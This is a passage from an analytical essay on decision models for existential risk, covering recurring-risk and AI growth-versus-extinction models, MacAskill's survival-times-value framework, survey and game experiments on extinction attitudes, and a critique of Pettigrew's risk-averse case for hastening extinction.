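The first part is never more than fv. The second part is the extra chance of reaching the safe period multiplied by the value of that period, and it can be very large. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.01% afterwards, a 10% cut is worth 160v, or 16v if the later risk is 0.1%. (The paper's text gives 160 for the 0.1% case, but its table and formula both give 16.) If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the value falls to about 0.1v in both cases, because humanity has almost no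 chance of reaching the safe period.

In this version, a higher risk now can make the project more valuable. For a given later risk, r(1 − r)^(N−1) is greatest when r is 1/N. The value of cutting the risk by a tenth therefore peaks at r = 50% if the danger lasts two centuries and at r = 10% if it lasts ten. So people who think the risk is high this century can defend their position, but only if they expect the risk to fall soon afterwards.

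Thorstad doubts that Sagan and Ord have good reasons for this optimism. They hope that humanity will become wiser, for instance by becoming more united. But some countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so a united world would have at most twenty times as many people to protect as those countries do. That is far short of the 200-fold fall in risk, from 20% to 0.1%, that gives a value of 16v.

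A better argument comes from a growth model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. As societies get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that consumption drives the risk in this model, while the dangers that worry pessimists most come from new technology. Safety research can also create dangers, since technology for deflecting asteroids could be used to send one towards Earth. Countries may also underspend on safety because most of the benefit goes to others. Thorstad leaves aside the argument that advanced AI could end the dangerous period.

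These objections show that the risk may not fall, but even a small chance that it will is enough to change the answer. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the risk will stay at 20% forever, and thinks there is a 1% chance that it will fall to one in a million after two centuries. A 10% cut is then worth about 160v, nearly all of it from the 1% chance. The value would drop to that of a single century only if they put that chance at about 1 in 18,000. Thorstad's criticisms don't support a figure that low, though a reader who distrusts small chances of enormous value may still be unwilling to act on the result.

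Pettigrew's scenario depends on a fall of this kind. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100,000 chance of lasting a billion years, the risk of extinction must average no more than about 1 in 870,000 a century. He puts the risk for this century at 1 in 100. If it stayed at that level, neither long future would have any real chance of happening. Unless shorter miserable futures took their place, the donor should then support the Happy Future Fund at any k.

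### Twenty combinations of risk and value

Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* extends the model to 20 scenarios by combining four paths for the risk with five for the value of each year. The full report, Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, also varies how long a project's effects last, from one year to 2,000.

The risk can stay constant, fall after one dangerous period, return in a second dangerous period, or decline exponentially. The value of a year can stay constant, grow in proportion to time, its square or its cube, or follow a logistic curve, which rises quickly and then levels off. The table shows the value of removing one ten-thousandth of the risk for five years, as a multiple of the value of one year of the world as it is now.

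| Risk | Constant value | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.0027 | 0.025 | 0.34 | 180 |
| One dangerous period | 0.0089 | 0.91 | 182 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
| Two dangerous periods | 0.0073 | 0.74 | 147 | 44,100 | 6,990 |
| Exponential decline | 0.0005 | 0.0031 | 0.033 | 0.56 | 203 |

The lowest figure is about four hours of the present world, and the highest is longer than recorded history. This range depends on growth and safety together. Cubic growth multiplies the value of the project by nearly 700 if the risk stays constant, and by about 6 million if the risk is temporary. A fall in risk multiplies the value by 18 without growth, and by about 160,000 with cubic growth. Changing only one path from the top left-hand corner would therefore miss most of the effect. Logistic growth is the exception, because it comes early enough to matter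 even if humanity doesn't last long.

A project's value also depends on how long its effects last. With one dangerous period and constant value, a project whose effects last 50 years is worth ten times as much as one whose effects last five, but extending them to 500 years only doubles the value. Muñoz Morán suspects that few projects have effects lasting more than 50 years, because politics and technology change and someone else might have done the same work a few years later. If he is right, the highest value in his results is about 546,000 years of the present world. His text gives a maximum of two billion, which doesn't match his table.

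Rethink Priorities emphasises that the value is finite in all 20 scenarios, even if the universe lasts for ever. This is because the scenarios assume that the risk never falls to zero. In those with dangerous periods, it never falls below 1 in 10,000 a year, or about 1% a century. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, objects that with this floor, the chance of surviving another million years is only about 1 in 10^43. It argues that this in effect assumes that advanced civilisations can't last.

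The objection is serious because the floor has a large effect on the results. Lowering it to 1 in 100,000 would multiply the value of reaching safety by about ten if value stays constant, and by about 10,000 if value grows with the cube of time. Adding a second dangerous period lowers the figures in the table by only about a fifth. The 20 scenarios cover a wide range of paths for the next few thousand years, but they all exclude the very long futures that the argument for astronomical value relies on.

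### Faster growth against a chance of extinction

In the recurring-risk model, nobody has a reason to accept more danger. Jones adds a reason in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024), by assuming that AI raises economic growth but might kill everyone. His later work on how much to spend on reducing the same risk assumes the growth will happen.

In the first version, a society chooses how many years, T, to use the AI. Each year raises consumption at a rate g and brings a risk δ of extinction. After T years, consumption per person has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). The society maximises

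e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

where u is the utility of a year of life and death has a utility of zero. Using the AI for a little longer adds growth at the rate g, but risks losing everything at the rate δ. Let L be the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. The society should stop when

L = g/δ

Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so L is about 6 today. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra consumption matters less to them. How fast it rises depends on the curvature of utility, which Jones measures with a coefficient γ (gamma). Utility is the logarithm of consumption plus a constant when γ = 1, and it has an upper limit when γ is above 1.

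Jones assumes growth of 10% a year and a yearly extinction risk of 1%, so the society should stop when L reaches 10. With logarithmic utility, L rises by the same amount as the logarithm of consumption, which has to rise by 4. Consumption therefore grows 55-fold, which takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving that long is e^(−0.4), or 67%. With γ = 2 and today's consumption set to 1, L equals 7c − 1, so it reaches 10 when consumption has grown by only 57%.

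| γ | Years of use | Growth in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27-fold | 2% |

The one-in-three chance at γ = 1 depends on the yearly risk as well as on the curvature. If the yearly risk is 2%, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so the society should never start using the AI, whatever γ is. The break-even risk is about 1.67% a year. Curvature affects only how long the society should use the AI once it starts. If the yearly risk is only 0.5%, a society with logarithmic utility should use the AI for 140 years and accept a total risk of about 50%. Jones calls his two figures for the yearly risk "completely made up".

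People with different incomes should also disagree. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average should be willing to start if the yearly risk is below 4%, while someone who consumes twice the average should start only if it is below 0.8%.

### Ceilings on utility and longer lives

Jones's second version replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at the start. The table shows the largest chance of extinction a society should accept. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year.

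| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Infinite consumption is worth so little when γ is 2 because utility has a ceiling. A year of life has a utility of 6 today and can never exceed 7, so the AI can improve it by at most a sixth. Ordinary growth would eventually provide much of that improvement anyway.

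The benefit of longer lives has no such ceiling. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and Jones points out that this gain is "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. This gain accounts for almost all of the rise in the last column. With γ = 2 and no extra growth, a society should accept an extinction risk of about 26% to halve the death rate.

That figure depends heavily on how much the society discounts the future. Jones discounts future welfare by 1% a year after allowing for births, and deaths add another 1%. Halving the death rate lowers the total from 2% to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more, so a 25% risk of losing it is about break-even. If the discount rate after births were 3%, the same calculation would give a break-even risk of 12.5%, and if it were zero, 50%. In an example where Jones lowers that rate to −0.45%, the acceptable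 risk rises above 90% for each value of γ in the table.

If the AI doesn't lengthen lives, caring more about the future lowers the acceptable risk. At γ = 2, infinite consumption is worth a 3.1% risk of extinction to people who care more about the future, compared with 7.1% otherwise, because extinction destroys more while the benefit of consumption is still bounded. Whether longtermists should be more or less cautious than other people about this gamble therefore depends on how the AI affects health.

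The main weakness of the second version is that the society must take the gamble now or never. Jones acknowledges that it might be better to wait until the risk is lower, and we can calculate from his model how much lower it would have to be. With γ = 2 and a present risk of 4%, waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about 0.12 percentage points. If the AI would also halve the death rate, the society gives up more by waiting, so the risk has to fall by about 0.58 points. A society could therefore find a risk of 4% acceptable and still be wrong to take it this year.

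He also mentions the objection that the model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 10% of people, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people think extinction is worse, and on that view they should accept less risk than the table allows.

Jones calls γ a coefficient of risk aversion. A higher γ makes extra wealth less important compared with staying alive, so it strengthens the case for avoiding extinction. A higher k weakens that case in the four-future scenario, because one of the futures is long and miserable. So knowing that someone is cautious doesn't tell us which option they should prefer, unless we also know whether anything in the scenario is worse than extinction.

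### The chance of survival times the value of surviving

MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, argues that longtermists have concentrated too much on survival. Its supplement, Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), sets out the model behind the argument:

value of the future ≈ S × F

S is the probability of getting through this century without a catastrophe that makes a future of almost no value nearly certain. F is the expected value of the future if humanity survives, on a scale from 0 for extinction to 1 for the best feasible future.

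A complete version would include a third factor, the chance of surviving all the later centuries. Forethought assumes that neither kind of work can change this chance, so the factor multiplies the value of both equally and doesn't affect how they compare.

MacAskill illustrates the model with an S of 0.8 and an F of 0.1, which are close to his own views. Eliminating the risk to survival would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising F from 0.1 to 0.125 would be as good as making survival certain.

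In general, the ratio between the two gains is

[S/(1 − S)] ÷ [F/(1 − F)]

which compares the odds of survival with the corresponding odds for F. In this case it is 4 divided by 1/9. With S at 0.65 and F at 0.5, the ratio is only 1.9. With S at 0.99 and F at 0.01, it is 9,801. The result depends most on F, because people disagree more about how good a surviving future would be than about whether humanity will survive the century. MacAskill's low estimate rests on a separate argument that the best futures are a narrow target which people are unlikely to hit by default.

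The ratio measures how much there is to gain but, like Posner's test for asteroids, leaves out how much anyone can achieve. Parson's objection therefore applies here too. On MacAskill's figures, work on the quality of the future is the better investment only if the share of the shortfall in F it removes is at least 1/36 of the share of the risk to survival that the same money would remove. Nobody has measured how these shares compare for any real project.

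Forethought instead roughly guesses that the difference in scale is about 100 to 1, and that work on F is 10 to 100 times more neglected but also 10 to 100 times less tractable. If neglectedness and tractability cancel out, work on F would be about 100 times better. MacAskill claims only that the two kinds of work are roughly comparable in value, because he is so unsure about tractability.

Forethought gives a reason to think that tractability can't differ too much between problems. Suppose that doubling the resources for a typical problem solves a tenth of it. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to solve a tenth. Some problems are that hard, but Forethought thinks they are usually impossible in principle or ones that nobody knows how to approach. This argument addresses how hard it is to make an improvement, but it doesn't show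 that the improvement will last. A law on the rights of digital minds or the ownership of resources in space raises F only if its effects continue for most of the future.

S and F may also be related. Forethought imagines that the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. The well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and an F of 19%, while the badly run one has a 38% risk and an F of 1%. If work on survival prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that it has saved the badly run world, so the expected F is 1.9% instead of 10%. With these numbers, the ratio rises from 36 to about 185. The relationship could also go the other way. If AI systems can do far more with existing hardware than they do now, an AI takeover is more likely, but a good future could also be better.

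F is an average, so it can hide the outcomes that matter most to a risk-averse donor. If we treat the long happy future as the best feasible one, Pettigrew's scenario has an S of 0.99 and an F of about 1 in 100,000. A donor who maximises expected utility should conclude that improving F could gain far more than improving S. But if we calculated F with REU at k = 1.5, it would be negative, which contradicts Forethought's assumption that F is positive.

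The choice of scale causes another problem for Pettigrew's figures. Forethought defines the best feasible future as the one at the 99.99th percentile of possible outcomes. A future with a chance of 1 in 100,000 lies beyond that point, so the middling future would count as the best feasible one and F would be about 1,000 instead of at most 1. Comparing ceilings works only if the very best futures are likely enough to fall within the scale.

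### Why the same number can matter in one scenario and cancel in another

The risk in later centuries determines the value of safety in the recurring-risk model, but it cancels out in MacAskill's because the two models compare different alternatives. Thorstad compares protecting humanity with helping people alive today, and the value of that help doesn't depend on how long humanity lasts. MacAskill compares two ways of improving the long-run future, and a short future would make both less valuable.

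It is therefore risky to ignore a parameter in one scenario because it made no difference in another. The table lists what decides the choice in each scenario and the assumptions behind the answer.

| Scenario | Choice | Decisive parameter | What it holds fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four futures | Hasten or prevent extinction | How likely and how good or bad the alternatives to extinction are, together with k | How a gift divides probability among the surviving futures |
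| Recurring risk | Make this century safer or help people now | The risk in later centuries, together with growth in value | Extinction as the worst outcome, and a known path for the risk |
| Growth against extinction | Use a dangerous technology or do without it | The yearly risk for whether to start; the curvature of utility, longer lives and the discount rate for how much risk to accept | The level of risk, with no option to wait or make the technology safer |
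| Survival times value | Make survival more likely or the future better | F, and how far a given effort can change it | Survival after this century, and a positive F |

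## What do people choose when shown such scenarios?

Psychologists and economists test which parameters influence people's choices by giving different groups scenarios that differ in one respect and comparing their answers. They have tested in this way the value of the future, the probability of extinction, the effect of spending and the attitude to risk.

### The value of the future

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's guess about how most people would compare his three outcomes. They replaced his nuclear wars with an unspecified catastrophe, and lowered the smaller death toll from 99% of people to 80% to make recovery more believable. Most participants ranked no catastrophe as the best outcome and extinction as the worst. The researchers then asked those participants which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and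 the 80% catastrophe or the one between the 80% catastrophe and extinction. The table shows how many chose the second, as Parfit did.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People working on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three outcomes only | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | | |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | | |
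| Reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | | |
| Survivors have a very long and very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The British sample had 1,251 people, the American one 855 and the Oxford one 196. The last column covers 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause.

Parfit correctly predicted that most people would disagree with him. Schubert and colleagues think most people concentrate on the victims, because more agreed with Parfit when the catastrophe killed zebras or sterilized people instead of killing them. Among Americans, however, the increase for sterilization was small enough to be chance. The reminder said that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and go on to a long future, but would have no future after extinction. It gave no probabilities or values, yet it doubled the share who agreed with Parfit, so many people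 had probably not considered the future at all. But it put "the long-term consequences" in bold type, so participants may have guessed what the researchers wanted them to consider.

The version with a very good future removes war, crime and depression, but it also makes the future long and guarantees that humanity recovers to its original size. We therefore can't tell how much of the rise from 50% to 77% comes from the quality of the future and how much from the guarantee of recovery. Alexandrie and Eden's population models showed that such a guarantee can matter a great deal.

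The question also measures the gaps only roughly. People who agree with Parfit judge extinction to be more than twice as bad as the smaller catastrophe. But the break-even ratio was ten in the earlier example of a government that can remove only one of the two risks, so many of them might still choose to prevent the smaller catastrophe.

People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were somewhat more likely to agree with Parfit. Schubert and colleagues suggest that others might agree too if they thought more carefully. That is possible, but people who do well on such tests may differ from others in many ways, and we can't use a correlation to determine which of the two gaps is greater.

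### The probability of extinction

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked people how likely extinction is this century and how likely it would have to be for preventing it to become society's very highest priority. In a sample of 185 Americans, the median answers were 5% and 30%. In a Chinese sample of 143, they were 15% and 40%.

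In the American sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority, but 71% said the probability of extinction would have to be higher than their own estimate to justify that priority. At least a third therefore contradicted themselves. When another 251 Americans ranked eight social issues, extinction came sixth on average, below law and order and above transport.

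The researchers then tried to change the required probability by asking half of a sample of 1,000 Americans to consider a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people before they answered the question about extinction. This lowered the median probability required for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. But when participants divided limited resources between extinction risks and issues such as healthcare and education, the two groups' priorities were practically the same, at 0.64 and 0.54 on a scale from −3 to +3.

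A short course in expected value didn't change priorities either. Among 568 Americans, those who took the course required nearly the same probability as those who didn't (20% and 22%). Their median estimate of the chance of extinction was lower, at 5% compared with 12%.

Coleman and colleagues conclude that people's priorities may be relatively fixed and may not come from their beliefs about probability. Those priorities can still be rational because, as in the smallest case, a precaution's value depends on how far it lowers the risk. Someone who thinks extinction is fairly likely but hard to prevent can reasonably put healthcare first. In the surveys, 92% of Americans thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly. The size of the reduction people expect from a given amount of money should matter most to their choice, but the surveys didn't measure it, as Coleman and colleagues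 acknowledge.

### Dividing money among several risks

In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked participants to divide a budget among several independent dangers, any one of which would end humanity, and told them exactly what their money would achieve. The aim was to maximise the chance of surviving all the dangers, which is the product of the chances of surviving each one. Precautions interact in this task because surviving one danger is worth little if another then kills everyone, whereas in Martin and Pindyck's model they interact because paying for one leaves society poorer.

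Suppose humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one danger and a 40% chance of surviving another. The whole budget could raise either the 4% to 9% or the 40% to 80%. The first option is better, even though the second is an improvement eight times as large in percentage points. The first gives humanity a 3.6% chance of surviving both dangers (9% of 40%), while the second gives it a 3.2% chance (4% of 80%).

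Dividing the money is better still. Let s be the chance of surviving a danger without any spending, and a the amount the whole budget would add to it. If a share v of the budget goes to that danger, the chance of surviving it is s + av, which equals a(s/a + v). The product for two dangers is therefore

a₁a₂ × (s₁/a₁ + v₁) × (s₂/a₂ + v₂)

Since v₁ and v₂ add up to 1, the two brackets have a fixed sum, and their product is greatest when they are equal. The money should go first to the danger with the lower ratio of s to a, until the brackets are equal or the money runs out. This gives

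v₁ = 1/2 + (s₂/a₂ − s₁/a₁)/2

with v₁ set to 0 or 1 if the formula goes outside that range. In the example the ratios are 0.04/0.05 = 0.8 and 0.4/0.4 = 1, so 60% of the budget should go to the first danger. The chance of surviving both is then 3.92%.

An even split would give 3.90%, so the exact division hardly matters in this case. It matters much more if the survival chances are 10% and 60% and the budget could add 30 percentage points to either. The best plan is then to spend all the money on the first danger, which gives a 24% chance of surviving both, compared with 18.75% for an even split and 9% if all the money goes to the second danger. Someone who added the two survival chances instead of multiplying them would see no difference between these plans.

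In the first experiment, 783 Americans each divided an imaginary $100 million among three dangers in six different problems. They departed from the optimum in two ways:

- They spread the money too evenly. The difference was roughly that between a division of $60 million, $34 million and $6 million and one of $50 million, $28 million and $22 million. Some of this may come from averaging over people, since participants who each back a single project can produce an even average.
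- They paid too little attention to the chance of survival. In a simple model that the researchers fitted to the answers, participants gave the effect of spending about 80% of the weight it should have had, but gave the existing chance of survival only about a quarter.

Elga and colleagues then presented the problems in two other ways. A group of 797 people saw the effects as increases in the chance of survival instead of reductions in risk. Another 492 also saw the factor by which the whole budget would multiply each chance, which contains all the information they needed about the ratio of s to a. Neither presentation improved people's choices. Allocations in the different versions were closely correlated, and the fitted weight on the chance of survival was even lower in the new ones. The researchers also report that average allocations were the same in all versions, but that test had to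 give this result because every division of the budget adds up to 100%.

The participants had a stated goal and all the numbers, so we can call these departures mistakes without settling any moral question. Schubert and colleagues' question about Parfit's outcomes has no comparable standard for judging answers, because people can reasonably disagree about what is lost when humanity dies out.

The mistake about survival chances may matter little in practice, however. A commenter on Elga's Effective Altruism Forum post about the study points out that when all the risks are small, the total risk is nearly the sum of the individual risks. The money should then go wherever it removes the most risk per dollar. If the chances of surviving two dangers are 4% and 40%, a dollar does more good against the greater danger if it raises that survival chance by more than a tenth as much as it would raise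 the other. If the chances are 90% and 99%, it has to raise it by more than 91% as much. Ignoring the existing survival chances would therefore rarely change the best choice when the risks are that small.

The experiment assumed that each dollar achieved as much as the last. Under that assumption, spreading the money evenly would still be a mistake at that level. Elga and colleagues acknowledge that real projects usually have diminishing returns, which often make it sensible to spread the money. Participants may have applied a habit that works well elsewhere to a problem where it doesn't. The researchers suggest showing decision-makers complete spending plans, each labelled with the overall chance of survival, so that they don't need to work out how the projects combine.

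### Reaching a target together

Survey respondents earned the same amount whatever they answered. Experiments with games put real money at stake, but their outcomes also depend on whether other players do their part.

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) describes a game in which six players each receive €40. In each of ten rounds, each player can put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches €120, it pays for a newspaper advertisement about climate change and the players keep whatever they have left. If it doesn't, they have a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing their remaining money, depending on the version.

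The game isolates the probability of catastrophe. If everyone contributes €20, each player keeps €20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each player can expect to keep €4 when the probability of loss is 90%, €20 when it is 50% and €36 when it is 10%. A risk-neutral group should aim for the target only if the probability of loss is above 50%, and a group with k = 1.5 only if it is above about 37%.

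Most groups in the original experiment missed the target, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018). Missing it makes financial sense when the probability of loss is 10%. But at 90%, where each player would be five times better off if everyone contributed, only half of the ten groups reached the target. Players couldn't talk to each other, and groups succeeded much more often in later experiments that allowed communication.

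*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) used a similar game to separate uncertainty about the damage from uncertainty about the threshold. In Magdeburg, Germany, 400 students played in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip bought paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, everyone lost money. Before buying, players proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

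The threshold was either 150 chips or a random number from 100 to 200, and the loss was either €15 or a random amount from €10 to €20. With a known threshold, 18 of the 20 groups avoided the loss, including all ten that didn't know how large it would be. With an uncertain threshold, all 20 groups suffered the loss. They proposed higher targets than the other groups, about 167 chips on average, but bought only about 79.

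An uncertain threshold can weaken a player's incentive to buy chips. If the threshold is 150 and the other nine players buy 135, the last player can save €15 by spending €6 on the remaining chips. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip within that range lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. The buyer gains €0.15 from the lower risk and the €0.05 that every chip pays, but an expensive chip costs €1. The group as a whole gains €2 from that chip, so it should buy 200 chips even though no member gains by buying the expensive ones. Uncertainty about the damage has no such effect, because the expected loss is still €15.

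By the same reasoning, if the threshold has a range of w chips, an expensive chip is worth buying for oneself only if 15/w + 0.05 is at least 1. The break-even range is about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with five versions of the game, each with ten groups:

| Possible thresholds | Width of the range | Groups that made sure of avoiding the loss |
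|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 |

With a range of ten chips, the other six groups still had at least a 30% chance of escaping. The theory predicts the change between ten and twenty chips. The results for the known threshold and the widest range match those from 2012 so exactly that they are probably the same data, in which case only the three middle rows are new.

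Other research supports the main finding. In the experiment reported in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2015), every group succeeded when it knew the threshold, and uncertainty generally made success harder. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025) summarizes the literature and reaches the same conclusion, but adds that people cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

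These games involve small sums, and the theory predicts that the stakes matter. If the loss were €100 instead of €15, the break-even range would be about 105 chips, so even a threshold between 100 and 200 would give each player a reason to contribute if the others did. So we can't infer from the students' failure that countries facing a much worse loss would also fail. Whether they would depends on how large the loss is compared with the cost of preventing it, and on how uncertain the threshold is.

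Barrett and Dannenberg classed most of the students in the 2012 experiment as risk-averse, based on how the students described themselves, but these students did not behave visibly differently from the others. Each player's best choice depended much more on what the other nine would do than on the player's own attitude to risk.

### One large accident or many small ones

A more direct way to study attitudes to risk is to ask whether people would rather prevent one large accident or many small ones with the same expected number of deaths. Someone who applies REU with k = 1.5 to the number of deaths should treat a 1% chance of 100 deaths as about as bad as 1.5 deaths for certain. Anyone with k above 1 should therefore prefer to prevent the large accident.

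When people make such choices for society, they usually prefer to accept the risk of a large accident. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) lists 19 results from studies of these choices, of which 13 show this preference, three show a preference for avoiding the risk, and three are mixed. In a study of the London Underground by Jones-Lee and Loomes, 222 people compared 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident with the same number in separate accidents. 67% thought the separate accidents were worse, and 20% thought the single accident was. When they chose how to spend a safety budget, 23% preferred to reduce large accidents.

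In an earlier study by Slovic and colleagues, several hundred students chose between preventing accidents that kill one person and preventing accidents that kill 300. More than 70% preferred to prevent the single-death accidents, even though preventing the large ones would have reduced expected deaths by 10% more.

These answers may reflect views about fairness rather than attitudes to risk. In one study, 53 people decided how to share a limited supply of serum among 100 islanders. All but one gave everyone the same small dose instead of giving half the islanders a larger dose and the others nothing. The equal division made a very large number of deaths more likely, but it was fairer, and participants' views about fairness almost perfectly matched their choices. The type of danger also affects people's answers. They were averse to large accidents in a study of nuclear power but not in one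 of road traffic.

Rheinberger and Treich warn that such questions are necessarily hypothetical, since researchers can't make real deaths depend on the answers. Few participants have ever made decisions for a whole society, and the questions usually leave out what safety costs. Most of the scenarios also involve fewer than 1,000 deaths, so they can't show how people would weigh a risk to humanity's entire future.

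The results are still a problem for Pettigrew's proposal to base k on the risk attitudes of everyone affected. He expects those attitudes to be cautious, but most of these studies find that people are risk-seeking when other people's lives are at stake, which would favour the Happy Future Fund.

The wording of the question can also change which option most people choose. In a well-known problem, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one in three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. When the political scientist James Druckman described the results as lives saved, 68% of participants chose the certain option. When he described them as deaths, 23% did, and when he gave both descriptions, 43% did. Every version has the same outcomes and probabilities, so no single value of k can explain the difference. Anyone who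 wants to take k from a survey must decide on other grounds which description gives people's considered view.

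## Is lack of realism a reason to reject what a scenario shows?

Whether a scenario's lack of realism matters depends on what the scenario is used for. An entirely imaginary case can refute a general claim about how people ought to choose. But a case used to advise a real donor has to resemble the donor's situation in the respects that determine the verdict. Pettigrew's four-future scenario is open to four objections: he made up the numbers, most people find the verdict absurd, the donor chooses only once, and the scenario includes only the outcomes he could think of.

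### Invented numbers

Pettigrew chose specific probabilities and values to make his calculations concrete, and later varied many of them. He was attacking a general view, which he attributes to longtermists, that their favoured projects do the most expected good on any plausible account of goodness and that morality requires us to choose on that basis. To challenge that requirement, he needs only one set of beliefs, values and attitudes to risk that a reasonable person could hold and that supports a different choice. His numbers would need to be right, or at least on the right side of their break-even values, if he were recommending the Quiet End Foundation.

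He sometimes wants the stronger conclusion. His fourth premise is about what a moderately risk-averse person should do in our actual situation, and he hopes to have made it "pretty plausible" that longtermists should work towards extinction. The scenario can't support that, because at k = 1.5 the verdict changes if the long happy future has a chance of 1 in 45,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, and nobody can tell which is closer to the truth. The longtermist's recommendation also rests on guesses, but it would take a larger error to overturn it. Under expected utility, preventing extinction would do harm only if the long miserable future were about a hundred times as likely as the scenario assumes.

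Even as a challenge, Pettigrew's argument has to use numbers that somebody could reasonably accept, and its value for the middling future is the weak point. If an ordinary year is worth a hundredth of the best possible year, restoring the verdict at k = 1.5 requires a probability of about 1 in 100 for the long miserable future. A pessimist might accept that probability, but Pettigrew wanted to grant longtermists their optimism, including hundred-to-one odds in favour of the long happy future. With those odds and that value for an ordinary year, no probability for the long happy future restores the verdict at any moderate k. His challenge therefore works only against longtermists who think ordinary life is worth almost nothing compared with the best life.

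### An absurd verdict

An absurd verdict counts against REU because much of the rule's appeal is that it fits people's judgements. A critic made this point to Pettigrew in an online exchange, arguing that ordinary people would think you were insane if you asked them whether we should destroy the world to avoid a 1 in 10 million chance of a terrible future, when a wonderful one is far more likely.

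Pettigrew agreed that people would probably react this way. He thought expected utility would also shock them if they were asked whether to raise the chance of a billion-year future by 1 in 10^14 or save a million lives now. By his own figures, however, expected utility doesn't require raising the chance in that case, because the gain is worth 100,000 units and a million lives of 70 years could be worth up to 70 million. It would require doing so if the chance rose by 1 in 100 billion, but few people would find that much easier to accept.

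He also suggested that ordinary people might be rejecting the view that only pleasure and pain matter. The critic answered that the verdict requires only the assumption that the worst futures are at least as bad as the best ones are good. People who value other things can accept that too.

The critic's more important point is that expected utility has defences that don't depend on judgements about particular cases, so some counterintuitive results may not be enough to reject it. If REU has no other support, such results count more heavily against it. Pettigrew told another reader that Buchak has an argument that goes beyond the Allais paradox, though he admitted it is complicated and may have less force. So the critic overstates the case, but an absurd verdict is still a stronger reason to reject REU than to reject expected utility.

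But the critic's question is a poor test of either rule. Destroying the world would mean killing everyone, which most people would reject for reasons unrelated to risk. Hardly anyone also has an intuitive sense of the difference between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. Judgements about an even chance of 100 happy lives are better evidence, but using them here means extending them to chances thousands of times smaller.

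Pettigrew extends them with the formula R(x) = x^k, and this choice has a large effect. Suppose a second donor has the risk function 0.99x^1.5 + 0.01x, which is still risk-averse:

| Gamble | Worth to a donor with x^1.5 | Worth to a donor with 0.99x^1.5 + 0.01x |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 100 happy lives | 71.6 | 71.6 |
| 50% chance of 100 happy lives | 35.4 | 35.5 |
| 10% chance of 100 happy lives | 3.16 | 3.23 |
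| Better charity in the four-future scenario | Quiet End Foundation | Happy Future Fund |

No survey of ordinary gambles could reveal the difference between the two donors. But when the chance is 1 in 100,000, the second donor gives the long happy future about four times as much weight as the first donor does.

Colyvan (2013), in *Idealisations in normative models*, argues that many supposed norms of rationality are idealisations adopted for convenience. He compares them to the assumption in fluid mechanics that fluids can't be compressed. A risk function with a single exponent is an idealisation of this kind. It is harmless in the birdwatcher's case, but in the four-future scenario it determines which charity is better.

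### A choice frozen at one moment

Pettigrew's donor chooses once, and nobody makes any further decisions. In reality, people could wait, learn more about how the future is likely to go, and act on what they learn. Adding these possibilities does not always favour delaying extinction. In the two-planet example, under REU at k = 2, waiting for the technology is worth −15.5 and extinction now is worth −2. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh calculate that letting civilisation continue on both planets would be worth −4, so waiting is worse than that too.

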